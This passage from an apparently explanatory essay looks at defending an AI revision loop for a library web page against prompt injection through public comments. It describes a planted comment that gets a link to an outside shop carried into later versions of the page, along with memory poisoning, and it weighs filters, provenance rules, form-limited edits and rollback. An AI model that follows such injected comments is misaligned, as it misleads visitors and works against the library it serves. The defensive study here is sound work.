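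A filter on retrieved memories did more harm. It used a model to judge whether to trust each memory, without showing the model the question or the conversation the memory came from. It dropped 2.2 per cent of the memories it judged, and 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. A blind review of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two, and 26 of the others contained something relevant to the question. Accuracy hardly changed (+0.6 percentage points, 95 per cent interval −2.6 to +3.8) because the model could usually answer without the missing memory, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these mistakes.

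The fourth defence was a provenance check that blocked anything not from the user. It caused no loss, but only because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from and the program treated every turn as the user's. The result therefore doesn't show how much loss source-based rules cause. The losses in *Trojan Hippo Bench* are much better evidence of that. Bhowmik suggests giving the memory filter the original turn, which would provide some evidence about the source, but has not tested this.

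Such losses are also easy to mismeasure. In an earlier version of the study, the memory filter appeared to lower accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from the filtered runs using a different model from the baseline.

### The four rules in a revision loop

The library's loop cannot avoid untrusted text because it exists to collect the public's comments as feedback, whereas an email assistant can do some of its work without opening the inbox. The table applies the rules from *Trojan Hippo Bench* to the library's page.

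| Rule | Effect on useful comments | Effect on the planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the library's messages | The model reads each comment once, then loses it | The link can still enter version 3 |
| Store nothing after untrusted input | The history stops growing once the public comments | The link can still enter version 3 |
| Cut comments to 80 characters | Longer comments lose their detail | A short request for a link still fits |
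| Label and block publication | Every version from the second needs approval | A librarian can catch the link before visitors see it |

Together, the two storage rules limit each public comment to one round. This stops the planted comment from staying in view, but the rules must exempt the page, which the model wrote after reading untrusted text. The link can therefore still pass from one version of the page to the next.

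Labelling is the only one of the four that still helps after the link is on the page, and it works by requiring a librarian's approval. Publishing only version 10 takes one approval, but publishing every version takes nine, and the librarian may soon approve them without reading closely.

A more precise rule would specify what each source can change. Ouyang and Hou describe one for payments. An outside note can enter the model's input, but only a trusted source, such as a bill or a new request from the user, can set the recipient. If the model proposes the attacker's account, the program substitutes the one on the bill. In six simulated banking tasks, substitution and outright refusal both blocked every attack, and the user's task succeeded five times with substitution and four times with refusal. Six tasks are too few to rank the methods, but the principle fits the library well. A visitor's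 comment could change the type size but not add an outside web address, which only the library could supply.

### Turning comments into permitted edits

The library could enforce that principle by keeping the comments away from the model that writes the page. Das and colleagues list the dual-LLM pattern, a design of this kind, among existing defences. A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees that text uses the tools. Marking the boundaries of untrusted text, as Zhao and colleagues did with their prompt optimizers, still leaves that text in the input of the model that acts.

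If the reading model passed the other model a summary in its own words, the summary could contain the attacker's instruction. The reading model could instead be limited to filling in a form that lets it choose a type size, reorder sections, propose opening hours, add one of the library's prepared notes on access, or add a link from the library's approved list. Anything else would go to a librarian. The comments from earlier sections are useful for testing this design on paper.

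| Comment | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the type larger | Permitted edit |
| Add a note on wheelchair access | Permitted edit, in the library's own words |
| Link to an outside shop and keep the link in every later version | No approved address and no field for standing orders, so it goes to a librarian |
| The bookseller's open request for a link | Goes to a librarian |
| The library closes at six on Fridays | Fits the form whether or not it is true |
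| Four comments that gradually build a partners' section | No option to add sections, so all four go to a librarian |

The form stops the planted link without identifying the comment as an attack. The attacker might still fool the reading model, but the worst result would be an edit that the library had decided to allow. Even an allowed edit could mislead visitors by giving a false closing time, so the program should check proposed hours against the staff timetable. It should also limit how often the type size can change, because someone could ask for the smallest type in every round.

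The entries on the form contain none of the commenters' wording, so the program could keep every entry for all ten rounds. The model's input in round 6 would still show that a visitor had asked for the access note, which is a reason to keep the note when someone wants a shorter page.

The main drawback is lost flexibility. Opening hours, links and type sizes are easy to list in advance, but it is hard to predict what comments an essay or a new program will need. If half the comments didn't fit the form, the librarian would have to do much of the revision by hand. A free-text field would accommodate those comments, but it would also let injected instructions through again.

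### Restoring a clean version

None of these rules repairs a page that already has the link. Suppose a librarian notices it in version 7. The planted comment arrived in round 2, so version 2 is the last one the model wrote without it. The library can restore version 2, delete the comment, and rerun the legitimate comments from rounds 2 to 6 to produce new versions 3 to 7. This takes five model calls, and someone has to check the results because the model will not write exactly the same pages twice.

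Deleting the link from version 7 takes less work, and it is enough if the link was the comment's only effect. Ancestry records could help establish this by listing everything the model derived from the comment. But if the program gives full weight to everything in the input, the list will include every version since the third, so it won't help narrow down what the comment affected.

The library can restore version 2 only if it still has a copy. Under a three-round cap, the model writing version 8 would receive versions 5 to 7, so the library has to get the clean version from an archive outside the model's input. It can cap what the model reads without deleting its own records.

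Restoring the page also leaves in place any summary or memory note that the model wrote after reading the comment. The library has to remove these, or the link could return. Removing the comment itself is just as important, because in Zang and colleagues' experiments, correcting the plan did not stop every attack while the attacker's material stayed in the task.

Ouyang and Hou keep a permanent log in which deleting an entry adds a marker but leaves the original record in place, so an investigator can still see what the agent had stored and when. Sharma's signatures allow a cruder reset, in which changing the secret key invalidates every earlier entry. This removes the poisoned notes without anyone having to find them, but it also removes all the good ones.

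The library should restore the last version written before the planted comment arrived, even if some later versions look clean. If the model added the link only in version 5, for example, it still wrote versions 3 and 4 with the comment in its input, and the comment may have changed something less obvious than a link. The library can identify the version to restore only if the program recorded when each comment came in and who sent it.
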